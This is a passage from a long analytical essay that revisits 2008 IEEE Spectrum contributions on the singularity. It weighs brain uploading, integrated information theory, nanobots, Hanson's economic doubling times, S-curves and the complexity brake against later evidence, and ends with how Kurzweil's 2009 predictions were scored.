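This is a good argument against mind-reading but a weaker one against uploading. An upload only needs to work as the original did, without anyone having to interpret it. The childhood incident can affect Rose now only because it left a lasting change in his body, which a sufficiently complete copy would include. Rose's better point was that the brain may also process information through genes and hormones, which would make a complete copy much harder to produce.

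Horgan used these difficulties to argue against the Singularity as a whole, which he called a religious vision and not a scientific one. He was wrong about intelligence. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had told him that the most powerful computers could not tell cats from dogs unless someone painstakingly programmed them to. In 2014 the winning program in a public contest sorted photographs of cats and dogs with almost 99 per cent accuracy, after learning from labelled examples and without hand-written rules for whiskers or ears. Neither that program nor the language models that followed required anyone to crack the neural code.

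Horgan's case against early uploading has held up much better, though neuroscientists have made progress. In *Reverse Engineering the Brain*, also in the June issue, Sally Adee described a project to map the fruit fly's brain. Its director, Gerald Rubin, called this a 20-year problem and thought solving it would bring researchers a fifth of the way to understanding the human mind. In October 2024 an international team published the wiring of a whole adult fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation, which correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and make the fly feed. But they treated all the neurons as nearly identical units, so the simulation is far from a copy of a particular fly. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

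### Koch and Tononi on photodiodes

Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, began with people who remain conscious despite losing some ability. Dreamers are cut off from their surroundings and can barely move. An epileptic patient known as H.M. could form no new long-term memories after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus in 1953. Other patients lose language or stop showing emotion. Koch and Tononi concluded that consciousness does not require emotion, memory, attention, self-reflection, language, sensing the world or acting in it, and they assumed that a machine would not need them either.

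The cases do not fully support the conclusion. Each patient lacked only one or two of these abilities, so the cases do not show that something could lack them all and still be conscious. H.M. also had a normal memory for more than twenty years before he lost it.

In their view, consciousness requires integrated information. They compared a photodiode, a simple light sensor that beeps when a screen lights up, with a person watching the same screen. Both distinguish light from dark. The photodiode has only two possible states, so a dark screen rules out one alternative, which is one bit of information. A person who sees a dark screen is also not seeing a red screen, the Statue of Liberty or a child's piano recital, so the experience rules out an enormous number of alternatives.

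Having many possible states is not enough for consciousness, though. A camera sensor with a million on-off photodiodes can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different states, and nobody thinks a camera is conscious. Koch and Tononi explained that the photodiodes do not affect one another, so the sensor is only a million separate things. The information that counts is what the whole system has beyond what its parts have separately, a quantity they called Φ (phi).

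A simple example is a device with two cells, each on or off. Suppose each cell keeps its own state from one second to the next. Anyone who sees the device now can work out which of its four possible states it was in a second ago, which is 2 bits of information. Each cell alone supplies 1 bit, so the whole adds nothing and Φ is zero. Now suppose each cell instead takes on the state the other had a second earlier. The present state still gives 2 bits about the previous one. But one cell alone reveals nothing about its own past, so the information comes only from the two cells together, and Φ is 2 bits.

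The cerebellum, at the base of the brain, fits the idea. It has more neurons than any other part of the brain, but people can suffer widespread damage to it without losing consciousness. Tononi attributed this to its design, which consists of many small modules that hardly interact.

Calculating Φ for a large system is infeasible because it requires finding the weakest place to cut the system into parts. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but there are about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways to divide them into two groups. Koch and Tononi also used the worm as a warning about copying brains, since scientists had mapped its wiring by 1986 but still had no working model of its nervous system in 2008. They thought it more promising to start with a simplified design like a mammal's brain and let it evolve. As a step toward this, they mentioned Tomaso Poggio's layered networks at MIT, which learned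 to sort images but did worse when he moved them from cloudy New England to sunny California. Much larger layered networks later solved most of this problem.

### A test that machines now pass

Since nobody could measure Φ in a real machine, Koch and Tononi proposed a new kind of Turing test, in which the examiner shows the machine a picture and asks what is happening. Their example was a frame from the film *Repo Man*. A conscious machine should recognise a liquor-store robbery, see that one man has his hands up because the other is pointing a gun at him, and describe any other scene as well as a person could. They wrote that no machine came close to passing, and that even a program that could label thousands of objects might mistake a child with a toy pistol for a robber.

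Since 2023, general-purpose AI models have been able to describe pictures like this one, including who is threatening whom and why. They still make some mistakes about scenes that people find easy, so a strict examiner could fail them. But hardly anyone now thinks that describing every scene perfectly would prove a model conscious, and Koch and Tononi's own theory explains why. The test measures behavior, and two machines can behave identically yet have very different values of Φ, which depends on how a machine's parts physically affect one another.

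In 2008 Koch wrote, in a short companion piece, that computers without special quantum parts would probably be enough to reproduce the brain's functions, including consciousness. But Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argued that an ordinary digital computer would experience almost nothing, even if it behaved exactly like a person or ran a faithful simulation of a human brain, because each transistor on an ordinary chip affects only a few others at a time, whatever program is running. They made the same case in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2017. Engineering Ethics Blog's *If you're reading this, you're conscious of reading* (2017) concluded that conventional AI would lead only to "a fancy adding machine", while hardware built like a brain might be conscious.

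If Koch and Tononi are right, someone who uploads their mind to an ordinary computer does not survive. Searle had reached the same conclusion with his Chinese room argument, but theirs uses a quantity that one could in principle calculate.

Integrated information theory also has some strange consequences. It implies that a single photodiode, which has a Φ of 1 bit, has a tiny amount of experience. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of very simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, even though it does nothing anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Aaronson thought this refuted the theory, since one of the few things people know about consciousness is that they have more of it than a grid does. Tononi answered that intuitions about grids are not evidence. Neither man could test his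 position, because a grid cannot report whether it is conscious.

### The test of 2025

Scientists can test what Koch and Tononi's theory implies about human brains. Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, compared it with a rival theory whose main proponent is the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. According to Dehaene's theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the cortex playing a central part. Koch and Tononi expected consciousness to depend on the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiments and committed to predictions before anyone collected the data.

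The team showed 256 participants faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity by three methods. Activity at the back of the cortex lasted as long as the picture did, as Koch and Tononi's side had predicted. But the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony between areas at the back that their theory also required. Dehaene's side had predicted a burst of activity at the front when the picture disappeared, but this was mostly missing. In the press release, idw's *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025), the team said the results challenged core assumptions of both theories. Tononi's supporters counted two of their three predictions as confirmed.

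Nobody measured Φ, and an experiment on where consciousness occurs in the brain could support Koch and Tononi's claims about anatomy without supporting their view of computers. Under Dehaene's theory, a program organised like his workspace might be conscious on any hardware, but under Koch and Tononi's, no program would be conscious on an ordinary chip.

Koch had already lost a bet with the philosopher David Chalmers, made in 1998, that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. He conceded in 2023. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* covers both the bet and the experiment. In autumn 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Tononi, Koch and other supporters replied in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025 that their critics started from what a system does, while they themselves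 started from experience. In PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, the philosopher Tim Bayne recalled that his 2022 review with Anil Seth listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain, and that a broader count two years later passed 200.

### Brooks on a period, not an event

In *I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot*, Brooks wrote, "I am a machine. So are you." He saw no reason in principle why engineers could not reproduce human intelligence, emotion and even consciousness in silicon and steel. But he expected machines to improve generation by generation as companies found uses for them. "The singularity will be a period, not an event," he wrote, and he strongly suspected that truly human-like machines would not arrive before 2030.

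Brooks named four abilities such a machine would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought this might take 10 years or 100. He also wondered whether intelligence might involve something other than computation, in which case researchers would need a new framework. Vinge acknowledged that this could stop the Singularity.

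By 2026, computation had been enough for most of the abilities on the list. Language models write better than most adults. Vision models recognise far more kinds of object than a two-year-old, though a toddler needs fewer examples to learn a new one. On social understanding, James Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs and hints but was worse at spotting tactless remarks. Robots can do particular jobs well, but none has a six-year-old's general dexterity.

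Brooks was right that the change would be gradual enough for companies to sell each generation of machines. His argument that machines would not take over looks weaker. He expected people to stay a step ahead by putting the same technology into their own heads and bodies. So far the most capable systems run in data centres, while brain implants that connect to computers have reached only a small number of people, most of them paralysed.

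His own forecasts became more cautious shortly before language models improved. In IEEE Spectrum's 2017 survey, *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, he said it would take well over a century, and perhaps many hundreds of years, to build machines recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as people. His answer again combined two of the three questions, intelligence and consciousness. He could still be right about consciousness, but his forecast for intelligence now looks wrong.

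In 2021 and 2022, Brooks wrote twelve monthly columns for the magazine, and he lists them in *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles*. In one he argued that nearly every successful use of AI either kept a person involved or did little harm when it failed. In another he returned to his doubt that the brain works by computation.

His recent criticism is mostly about robots, with which he has much more direct experience. In a September 2025 essay he argued that companies were wasting billions of dollars by training humanoid robots on videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and video doesn't record what they detect. He wrote that neural networks had succeeded with speech and images only after engineers had spent decades learning to record sound and light, and that nobody had done the same for touch. He expected that in 15 years many successful "humanoids" would have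 hands unlike human ones and wheels instead of feet. In January 2026 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in real use would stay far below that of human hands beyond 2036.

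## IEEE Spectrum in 2008 on runaway growth

Three more contributors to the June 2008 issue wrote about the claim that progress will speed up until people can't follow it. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt Technical University, denied that progress was speeding up. Richard Jones, a British physicist, doubted that the molecule-sized robots in Kurzweil's forecasts would work inside the body. The economist Robin Hanson thought a sudden jump in growth might well come, but he based this on the history of farming and industry rather than charts of computing power.

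### Nordmann's grandmother

The subtitle of Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008) calls the singularity story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Nordmann began by comparing his grandmother's lifetime with his own. She was born in the 1880s, died in the 1960s, and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, plastics, nuclear power, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen computers spread, the contraceptive pill change society, and men walk on the moon, which had few consequences.

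Such lists depend on who draws them up. One reader of the magazine's website shared Nordmann's impression, but concluded that he had proved himself wrong after listing the changes since about 1957, which included magnetic resonance imaging and container shipping. Nordmann also wrote that deaths from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated". He was wrong about stroke, for which the age-adjusted American death rate had fallen by about 70 per cent since 1970.

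The economist Robert Gordon later supplied better evidence for Nordmann in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Gordon used economists' usual measure of technical progress, total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain. In the United States it grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.6 per cent from 1970 to 1994. It recovered to 1 per cent as the internet spread, then fell to 0.4 per cent in the following decade. These figures don't show the doubling every ten years that Kurzweil had claimed for the pace of technical progress as a whole.

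Nordmann also complained that forecasters took one unusual trend and applied it everywhere. Moore's law held partly because chip makers adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to keep up. Nobody was doing that for medicine or neuroscience. His best example was the brain-computer interface, a device that lets a person control a computer with brain signals. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute this way, and in 2006 they could send 40 bits, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 the method would be as fast as speech.

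The growth rate behind that date apparently came from computer chips. Speech at 150 words a minute is about 6,000 bits a minute, assuming five letters a word and 8 bits a letter. Going from 40 to 6,000 bits a minute takes a little over seven doublings, which over fourteen years is about one every two years, the pace of Moore's law. The two measurements themselves imply a doubling every eleven months, which would have reached the speed of speech by about 2013.

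Nordmann was too pessimistic in thinking that progress would stall because sending the bits took so much concentration. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a paralysed woman with electrodes in her brain could communicate at 62 words a minute, roughly 40 per cent of the speed of conversation, though the system got about a quarter of the words wrong. But the system worked by detecting the commands her brain sent to her mouth as she tried to speak. It did not read her thoughts directly, which Nordmann had said would require far more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

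He also suggested why experts let such forecasts pass. Scientists are sceptical about extraordinary claims in their own field, he wrote, but in a large collaboration the physicist has to trust the physiologist, and each hopes the others' work will make their own more valuable.

### Why biology's machines are soft

Jones looked up two papers that Kurzweil had cited for a claim about Jones's field. Kurzweil had written that by 2030 nanobots, robots of microscopic size, would create a convincing virtual reality inside the brain. Jones reported what he found in *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, a 2009 post on his blog, Soft Machines. Kurzweil said that one paper described transistors that communicate with neurons without touching them, but in the experiment the neurons grew directly on the transistors. The other paper showed how to attach tiny semiconductor crystals to neurons, and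 mentioned using them to send signals only as a future possibility.

*Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* (Jones, 2008), an article written for the special report, was about whether the nanobots could work at all. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler had proposed building them like factory machines, from rigid gears and motors a few millionths of a millimetre across. They would arrange atoms in any pattern that physics allows. Jones illustrated the size of the job with a replacement pancreas. A cell has about 10¹⁴ atoms and a pancreas at least 80 billion cells, which makes 8 × 10²⁴ atoms. A single machine that placed one atom a second would need 250 million billion years. Drexler's solution was an assembler that builds other assemblers. After 60 doublings there would be about 10¹⁸ assemblers, which could finish the pancreas in under three months.

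Living cells seem to prove that this is possible. The ribosome, a molecular machine in every cell, reads genetic instructions and assembles proteins from them one unit at a time. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* recounts Drexler's view that if evolution could do this by accident with soft materials, engineers with diamond should do much better. Jones replied that the argument ignores the conditions inside a cell, which differ from those in a factory.

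One difference is that water is as thick as molasses for something so small. The physicist Edward Purcell calculated in 1977 that a bacterium that stops swimming coasts for less than the width of an atom. Another is Brownian motion, the random movement of small objects as water molecules strike them. At body temperature the molecules travel at more than 600 metres a second. Their blows nearly cancel out on a large object, but they make a part a few nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) jerk about and bend.

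Surfaces also matter much more. If an object shrinks to a thousandth of its length, its volume falls by a factor of a billion but its surface by only a million, so forces at the surface become a thousand times more important relative to its weight. One of these is the van der Waals force, a weak attraction between nearby molecules that makes small things stick together. Proteins are the stickiest of all, and the body is full of them. Jones asked what would keep them from coating a nanobot and clogging its gears.

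Biological machines work because they use these conditions. Molecules drift about at random until they meet others with matching shapes and stick to them, while badly fitting pairs shake apart. Semiconductor Digest's *Nature’s wiggly widgets offer nanotechnology model* reports that Jones compared this to building a bicycle by letting the screws bounce around until they land in the right holes. Proteins also move by changing shape, which requires them to be flexible, whereas a rigid gear has to withstand the jostling and doesn't benefit from it.

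### The reply from nanotechnology's advocates

The magazine's contents page said that nanobots "violate the laws of physics". Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* pointed out that Jones had never said so, and quoted a passage from his book in which he denied it. He had said that nobody knew whether complex rigid machines could survive at the nanoscale. He thought they would have almost no economic importance if they needed a vacuum and low temperatures.

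Ralph Merkle, who had sat beside Joy at Stanford, answered Jones with his colleague Robert Freitas. The magazine printed only one of the replies it received, so the Foresight Institute published theirs in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (Freitas and Merkle, 2008). They called Jones's points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones answered them point by point in his 2009 post.

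| Problem | Freitas and Merkle | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins stick to the robot | Engineers can already make surfaces that resist them | The coatings work well in the laboratory but much less well in the body |
| Debris jams the gears | The gears will sit inside sealed housings | Nobody has a convincing design for getting the right molecules in and keeping the rest out |
| Constant jostling | Diamond motors don't need it, as biological ones do | It would harm them, and there is no escaping it in the body |
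| Friction | Rigid surfaces can slide over one another with almost none | Parts this small are floppy even in diamond, and may lose energy as heat |

The main difficulty is the seal. A computer chip also has to come from an extremely clean factory, but it works in a dusty office because only electrical signals cross its casing. A nanobot that repairs cells needs openings to take in and give out molecules. The advocates' evidence was mostly about the gears. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Freitas and Merkle, reports simulations in which molecular gears and pumps worked well above their design speeds. Those results are relevant to friction but don't help with the openings.

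Jones admitted that none of his objections proved nanobots impossible, but he added that physics permitting something doesn't make it likely. Since then, the successes have come from the soft approach. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, given in billions of doses, use fatty particles about 100 nanometres wide to carry instructions into cells, where ribosomes follow them to build a viral protein. Engineers can also now design new proteins with AI, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. Nobody has built a diamond nanobot. Kurzweil needed nanobots to scan living brains, and Joy's gray goo needed self-copying assemblers, so Jones's objections make both the hope and the fear look more remote. They don't affect the forecast that machines will become intelligent.

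### Hanson's doubling times

Hanson agreed with Nordmann that growth had not sped up lately. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that world output had grown fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and that no single technology had affected the data much. He thought economies grow at a steady rate for very long periods and, very rarely, jump to a much faster one.

His evidence came from estimates of how fast each kind of economy doubled. For hunters he used population, which rose from about 10,000 to 4 million over 2 million years. The last row of the table applies the earlier jumps to today's economy.

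| Economy | Time to double | Speed-up over the one before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times | 10 by 2008 |
| Next, if the pattern holds | 3 weeks to 3 months | 60 to 250 times | |

The article gives "a week to a month" for the next doubling time, but speeding up a 15-year doubling time by 60 times gives three months, and by 250 times about three weeks. A doubling every week would require a speed-up of nearly 800 times. The date is also imprecise. Hanson wrote that the industrial era was already overdue to end if it had as many doublings as the two eras before it. If it had 16, as he estimated for an earlier era in which animals' brains grew, he expected the jump by about 2075, but six more doublings at 15 years each would put it near 2100.

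Two jumps are very little data, and Hanson said that anyone who confidently expected the pattern to continue would be a fool. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he noted that the printed article opened too boldly. It said he expected another such break, but his last draft had said only that one might come.

His account of the cause is more persuasive than the pattern. Most innovations improve a small part of the economy, but about two-thirds of income in rich countries pays for labour, so a machine that replaced workers generally would affect almost everything. He thought the most likely such machine was an uploaded mind. The first might cost billions of dollars, but later copies could cost thousands. Machines had so far mostly raised wages, because doing one task cheaply makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Once machines could do nearly all tasks about as well as people, a small improvement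 would let them take over many at once.

Growth would then speed up for several reasons. Factories could make workers faster than parents can raise them, which Hanson thought might double or quadruple the growth rate. Computers also get cheaper faster than the economy grows, and they would improve faster still as people spent more on them. For growth to jump 60-fold, these last two effects would have to supply a further factor of at least 15. Hanson gave no calculation showing that they could.

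Hanson expected wages to fall below what people need to live on if machines took over every task, but he thought anyone who owned a little land or a few shares would be comfortable, because property values would grow as fast as the economy. Moravec had drawn a darker conclusion from similar economics, that robots would outbid people for matter, energy and space. Hanson also expected robots to pay "astronomical rents that would exclude most humans" from their cities, so the two men differ mainly over whether people would own enough property and be able to keep it.

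Hanson's argument holds only if machines do almost every task, because tasks depend on one another. If machines did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people still did the other 10 per cent at the old speed, the whole job would go only ten times as fast.

### Exponentials that turn out to be S-curves

Hanson's growth rates never reach a limit, but the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thought they must. Modis (2011) argued in *There Will Be No Singularity* that every real growth process that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve, the possibility that Hofstadter had raised at the 2006 Summit.

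Early measurements can't settle the question. Suppose, for example, that three quantities start at 1 and at first double every year. One has no ceiling, one has a ceiling of 100,000, and one has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 24,681 | 970 |

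If each measurement could be off by 10 per cent, an observer in year 5 couldn't tell the columns apart, although one quantity has 32-fold growth left and another has more than 3,000-fold. In year 7 the lowest curve is 11 per cent below the exponential, and the observer might begin to suspect a limit. An S-curve that has reached 3 per cent of its ceiling lies 3 per cent below its matching exponential, and the same holds for any other percentage.

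Modis used this to estimate how much growth is left. He calculated that growth begins to look explosive at no later than about 13 per cent of its ceiling, which leaves room for a further factor of about eight. He rounds this to ten in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. But the estimate assumes that the world has reached that point, and Hofstadter had already objected that where growth starts to look explosive depends on the chart. In year 5 of the example, growth might look explosive to someone who had watched from the start, and the ceiling could be 32 times or 3,000 times higher. An S-curve that levels off far above human ability would also be enough for most of what Kurzweil and Moravec predicted.

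As evidence that the slowdown had begun, Modis argued that American output no longer followed an exponential. Output has grown by a little over 2 per cent a year since 2000, against about 3.5 per cent in the half century before. But steady growth at a lower rate is still exponential, so the figures don't show that growth has a ceiling. Modis also wrote that if the past pattern of change were exponential, 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century. It did not, which counts against Kurzweil's claim about progress in general. Modis expected instead that the baby boomers would see more change than anyone before or after them, though Nordmann, a baby boomer, thought his grandmother had seen more.

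### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had also founded an institute that maps the brain. In October 2011 he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil's date of 2045 with *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would take a very long time.

Their argument, which AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out in numbered steps, starts with the claim that a singularity needs software as well as hardware. The software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these likely by 2045. Understanding the brain by then would require neuroscience to speed up enormously, but they expected it to slow down because of what they called the complexity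 brake. The deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, so each further step takes more work.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine with the genome-size argument he had used against Lanier, this time concluding that the brain must repeat a limited number of designs, as the cerebellum repeats one small circuit billions of times. The philosopher Lincoln Cannon argued instead, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), that engineers could scan and simulate a brain without understanding it. Allen and Greaves had already considered duplicating a brain and thought it unlikely, and so far they have been right.

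They were wrong about building from scratch, which is how engineers made language models. The complexity brake slowed neuroscience without slowing AI much.

Allen's brake does exist in technology, however. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues studied the research needed to sustain Moore's law. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the industry fell by half about every ten years, but chips kept improving because firms kept hiring more researchers. The industry therefore showed both Kurzweil's curve and Allen's brake. Progress can stay exponential for decades while each step gets harder, as long as the research effort grows fast enough. Whether AI can run away therefore depends heavily on whether machines can supply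 that effort themselves.

### Walsh's doubts about machines that improve themselves

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, doubted only that a machine would redesign itself at an exponential rate until it far surpassed people. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) still expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, and said that many colleagues did too.

Several of Walsh's six arguments show that runaway improvement is not guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely. A dog that thinks faster still won't play chess, so speed alone is not enough. Human intelligence is one point on a scale that runs from cockroaches upwards, and there is no reason to assume that passing it would trigger runaway improvement. Intelligence may have limits, as the number of stable friendships a person can keep seems to. Some problems are so hard that no growth in computing will solve them. Walsh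 conceded that AI often gets round hard problems by finding good answers instead of perfect ones, and that any limits on intelligence may lie well beyond the human level.

He thought one of the strongest arguments was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving oneself. People find it much easier to learn a new skill than to learn how to learn better. He wrote that recent advances in neural networks had come from larger data sets and more computing, and that the learning algorithms "have not improved themselves".

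He also made an argument from diminishing returns. If each generation of a machine improves by half as much as the last, the gains are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the machine never becomes more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start. But shrinking gains don't always add up to a limit. If they are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows forever, although it takes more than 12,000 generations to reach ten times the starting level. If each gain is larger than the last, the improvement runs away. Walsh's examples of AI systems that had stopped improving showed that returns often diminish, but not how fast.

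### AI systems that work on AI

Walsh's remark about learning algorithms stopped being true within ten years. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs. It made one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened the whole training by 1 per cent. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent experiment for two days on code for training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by 11 per cent. Both systems improved how models learn, but they did so by adjusting designs that people had chosen, and Walsh had said that such tweaking eventually stops producing gains.

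AI systems now write most of the leading laboratories' code and do a growing share of their research, but it is harder to establish how much faster this makes the work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from their own projects. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. METR repeated the experiment with later tools and reported in February 2026 that ten of the original programmers took about 18 per cent less time with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. This result probably understates the gain, because many programmers had refused to submit tasks they would have to do without AI. The tools have improved considerably since.

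Surveys tend to give larger numbers. Anthropic's staff told the company in August 2025 that AI made them about 50 per cent more productive, but the programmers in METR's study had also been sure of a gain that did not exist. Even an accurate figure for programming would overstate the effect on research, because the tasks that machines don't do limit the overall gain, which is also why Hanson's argument needs machines to do almost every task. Researchers must also wait for experiments to run, and Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing OpenAI bought for research in 2024 went on experiments, not on training the models it released. More programmers, human or artificial, don't shorten that wait unless they find ways to use fewer chips.

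In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, tried to answer Walsh's question about returns by estimating how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research, better software also means more research effort. Each doubling would then come sooner than the last if the figure were above 1, and later if it were below 1. Their middle estimate was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The range includes both Walsh's slowdown and Good's intelligence explosion, and a figure measured on human researchers might not hold for machines.

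### Spending and economic growth

The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars each year on data centres, which is partial evidence against runaway growth. Each generation of models has needed far more computing than the last, consistent with Allen and Greaves's brake, and machines do not yet fund or build that capacity themselves. The spending also supports Nordmann's point about Moore's law. AI companies plan their purchases around trends that relate a model's size to its performance, and those trends continue partly because of this spending.

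The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came from building machines, whereas Hanson's argument is about the work machines do. American output grew by a little over 2 per cent in 2025, no faster than its average since 2000.

The International Monetary Fund estimated that the world economy grew a little over 3 per cent in 2025. At that rate it doubles in about 21 years, longer than the 15 years Hanson started from. Nothing in these figures looks like a third jump, but Hanson expected little warning. He wrote that if the next jump were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth.

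## Checking the dated predictions

Kurzweil had already published the kind of dated forecasts that Kevin Kelly asked for in his 2000 letter to *Wired*. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the worlds of 2009 and 2019 in some detail, and Moravec gave the Stanford audience a timetable for robots. Several people have since tried to score Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, with results ranging from 30 to 94 per cent.

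### Turning a sentence into something to score

Much of the disagreement arises before scorers check the facts, when they divide Kurzweil's prose into separate statements. He wrote that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer in one study marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives one hit out of two, although the hit was only a prediction that most local roads would stay as they were. A scorer who treated the sentence as one prediction would record a miss.

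Predictions that use words such as "many" and "routinely" are harder to score. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong wrote rules for scoring them, which he published in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on Reddit and on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Nine people made 531 judgements on a five-point scale from true to false, each working through the list in a different random order. Armstrong told them to ask whether someone who believed the statement in 1999 could have profited from it. They were to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt, but to give full credit for obvious ones such as "computers will get faster". He also allowed two extra years, until 2011, for the predictions to come true.

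Kurzweil was more lenient about lateness. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he marks a prediction "essentially correct" if he expects it to come true within a year or two. He argues that his critics had said he was wrong by decades or centuries, so a delay of a few years supports him more than them. That is a fair answer to those critics, but he also writes that he took up forecasting since most inventions fail because of bad timing, and a delay of a few years can be ruinous for an inventor.

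Rodney Brooks avoided some of these problems by dating his predictions from the start. In January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050. He began scoring them once a year in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He judges his own predictions, but readers can compare each score with the date he chose in advance.

Independent scorers make mistakes too. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported in 2012 that experts' forecasts about AI were indistinguishable from other people's. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed with her.

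### The scores for 2009

Kurzweil scored his own predictions twice. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, reported the first tally in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* in late 2010, and Kurzweil gave the second in his own essay. Armstrong's nine volunteers and a separate group on Youtopia, a website that awarded points for good works, judged the same statements.

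| Scorer | Statements | Right or nearly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |

Rennie gave no percentage. He thought Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal and that most of the other predictions had so many loopholes that they could not be proved wrong.

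Kurzweil's prediction about wearable computers shows how the standards differ. He wrote that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings". He marked this correct. His evidence included iPods that people clipped to their sleeves, hearing aids with chips in them, and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He argued that "personal computer" should cover any computer that serves one person.

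Rennie was willing to call all of these computers. He pointed out that nobody would have objected if Kurzweil had stopped at "sizes and shapes", but that the rest of the sentence described something nobody would recognise as life in 2009. Under Armstrong's rules, a volunteer would probably have marked the prediction false or weakly false. An investor who believed it in 1999 would have put money into computerised rings and earrings, and would not have recovered that money because jackets had pockets for music players.

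Lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's 86 per cent and Armstrong's 42, since Kurzweil put only 12 of his 147 predictions in the "essentially correct" class, which covered the late ones. Splitting predictions into separate statements doesn't explain much either. If all 25 of Armstrong's extra statements and the 12 late predictions were misses, Kurzweil would still have 115 hits out of 172, or 67 per cent. The remaining 25 points come from how the scorers read the predictions and what they believed about 2009. A reader of Armstrong's results suggested that both sides could have had the facts wrong, because volunteers may not know the newest gadgets and Kurzweil may overestimate how widespread those gadgets are.

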